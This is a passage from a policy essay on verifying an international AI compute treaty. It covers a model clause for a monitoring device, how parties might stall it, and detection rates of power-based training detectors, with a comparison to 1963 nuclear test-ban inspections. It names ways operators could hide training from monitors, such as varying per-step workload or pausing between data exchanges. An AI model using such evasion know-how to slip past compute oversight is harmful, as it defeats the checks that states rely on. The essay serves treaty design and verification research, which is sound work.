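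The fallback might also be too weak. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if states do not trust chip monitoring, they may have to demand full visibility of every workload, or switch chips off and let rivals confirm it. The clause requires neither. Drafters who fear a single undeclared run more than Daley's agreement assumes would want the shutdown rule from the MIRI drafts instead.

In the third case one party stalls. If China delivers its 5,000 chips eight months late, the Panel does not have to decide why. Because the deadline has passed, inspectors stay at Chinese data centres until the chips arrive, while American data centres continue to receive monthly visits. This is safer than letting the device pass by default. The United States could also have an excuse for delay, since Washington and Beijing were still arguing over chip export controls after the Shenzhen summit, according to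 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Each country should probably keep its test chips on its own soil, with engineers from the other present, or the parties could use a neutral data centre of the kind Harack and colleagues discuss.

A country could also stall by delivering chips that behave differently from the ones it uses. The Panel could compare them with chips it picks at random from working data centres, but the draft clause does not give it that power. The negotiators should add it if they can. A government that values having its own people inside the rival's data centres may also prefer the fallback and hope that the tap fails.

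In the fourth case, a researcher finds a way in year five to train a model with long pauses between exchanges of data, and the tap classifies the training as ordinary use. The Panel tests the method in secret, and the tap misses 40 jobs in 100. Inspectors go in before the result is announced, because news that the tap does not work could encourage cheating. Only a failed test suspends the tap, so a government cannot get rid of it merely by claiming that it can be evaded.

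If the operator had to keep the data behind the hashes, the Panel can still apply an improved detector to traffic from before the discovery, and perhaps find out whether anyone had used the trick. Storing all the traffic between 100,000 chips for five years would cost too much, so the parties would have to settle for random samples. A cheat who chose carefully when to run the job might escape detection even with sampling.

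Time is a limitation in all these cases. A data centre with 100,000 H100s takes about 12 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a daily report and 48 hours for an explanation would leave time to act. One with a million would take 28 hours, so for sites that large the parties would need hourly reports or a rule that keeps the chips in separate groups.

### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to support a complete test ban, and Khrushchev had proposed three. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Daley points out that each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's figure.

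A rough calculation supports him. If inspectors had chosen at random from the 100 or so unexplained events a year that American experts forecast in 1958, three visits would have covered 3 per cent and seven would have covered 7 per cent. On the Soviet forecast of 20 events, the shares would have been 15 and 35 per cent. Inspectors would have chosen more cleverly, and the estimates were several years old, but it is hard to make a technical case that seven inspections were adequate and three were worthless. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

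The pass mark in the model clause is the same kind of number. One device already has published results, though only from simulations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the regular pulse training leaves in a data centre's electricity use. When the operator hid nothing, the method caught at least 96 per cent of runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding training that the paper tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work in each step worked well. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs.

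This device would fail under the model clause, with about 13 misses where the limit is four. In small experiments, however, an operator using the trick needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. A government might reasonably accept an 87 per cent chance of catching a cheat who also needs that much extra compute. Another might insist on 90 or 99 per cent. Trials can measure the detection rate, but they can't settle how high it should be.

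Power measurement could also back up a tap, because a cheat would have to fool both. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy by measuring the power drawn by a single chip. But no realistic treaty would give inspectors a probe on every chip, and a meter at the building's wall picks up a much less detailed signal. Kimpson and colleagues have not tested their meter on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

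In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents could assume that muffling an explosion in an underground cavity would be easy, while supporters could stress how difficult it was. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where opponents can present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify anything. He also describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and critics use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear.

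The clause limits this by making each side name its three methods before anyone knows which ones will work. The Panel tests any methods discovered later, without delaying the deadline. This moves some of the politics from the trials to the negotiation over the pass mark, where ministers can be held accountable for it. The clause does not offer a guarantee, so it will not satisfy senators who want one.

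### Objections to any such clause

The most practical objection is that governments may refuse to sign an agreement with uncertain duties. A government that might accept declarations and monthly visits could refuse a device that nobody has built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement without the clause has a 50 per cent chance of being signed and, once signed, a 30 per cent chance of ever getting good monitoring. If the clause lowers the first chance to 40 per cent and raises the second to 60, the overall chance of a well-monitored agreement rises from 15 to 24 per cent. By this measure, the clause in this example is worth having unless it more than halves the chance of signature.

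That calculation leaves out any value a weakly monitored agreement may have on its own. If the clause were the last obstacle to signature, I would not expect negotiators to hold out for all of it. They could drop the duty to install and keep the tests, the funding and the dates. The limit on what the tap may send out should reassure governments that mainly fear spying, but it won't reassure those that object to monitoring itself.

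Critics may also say that a promised tool excuses weak checks today. Ministers who will have left office by year three can tell a sceptical parliament that proper monitoring will start then. This is a good objection to a clause that only promises a tool. Under the model clause, inspections start at once and become heavier if the tap is late, so a government cannot use the future device as a reason to do less now. But the critics will be right if governments weaken the early inspections, for example by negotiating monthly visits down to one a year with two weeks' notice.

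Finally, either country can leave. Iran stopped honouring its promise to accept new monitoring technology after about five years, and the United States had already left that deal. As Daley says, a clause cannot create an interest in restraint. If one government decides that it is about to win the race for advanced AI, no default or deadline will stop it from leaving.

The notice period still has some value if monitoring continues. A large data centre could complete dozens of forbidden runs in twelve months, so notice would be nearly useless without taps and inspectors. With them, the other country would learn about new runs in time to respond. A government that ignored the notice period and expelled the inspectors would at least do so publicly. Without a clause like this, the same government could stay in the treaty, attend the technical meetings and delay the tap by repeatedly saying it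 needed more work.
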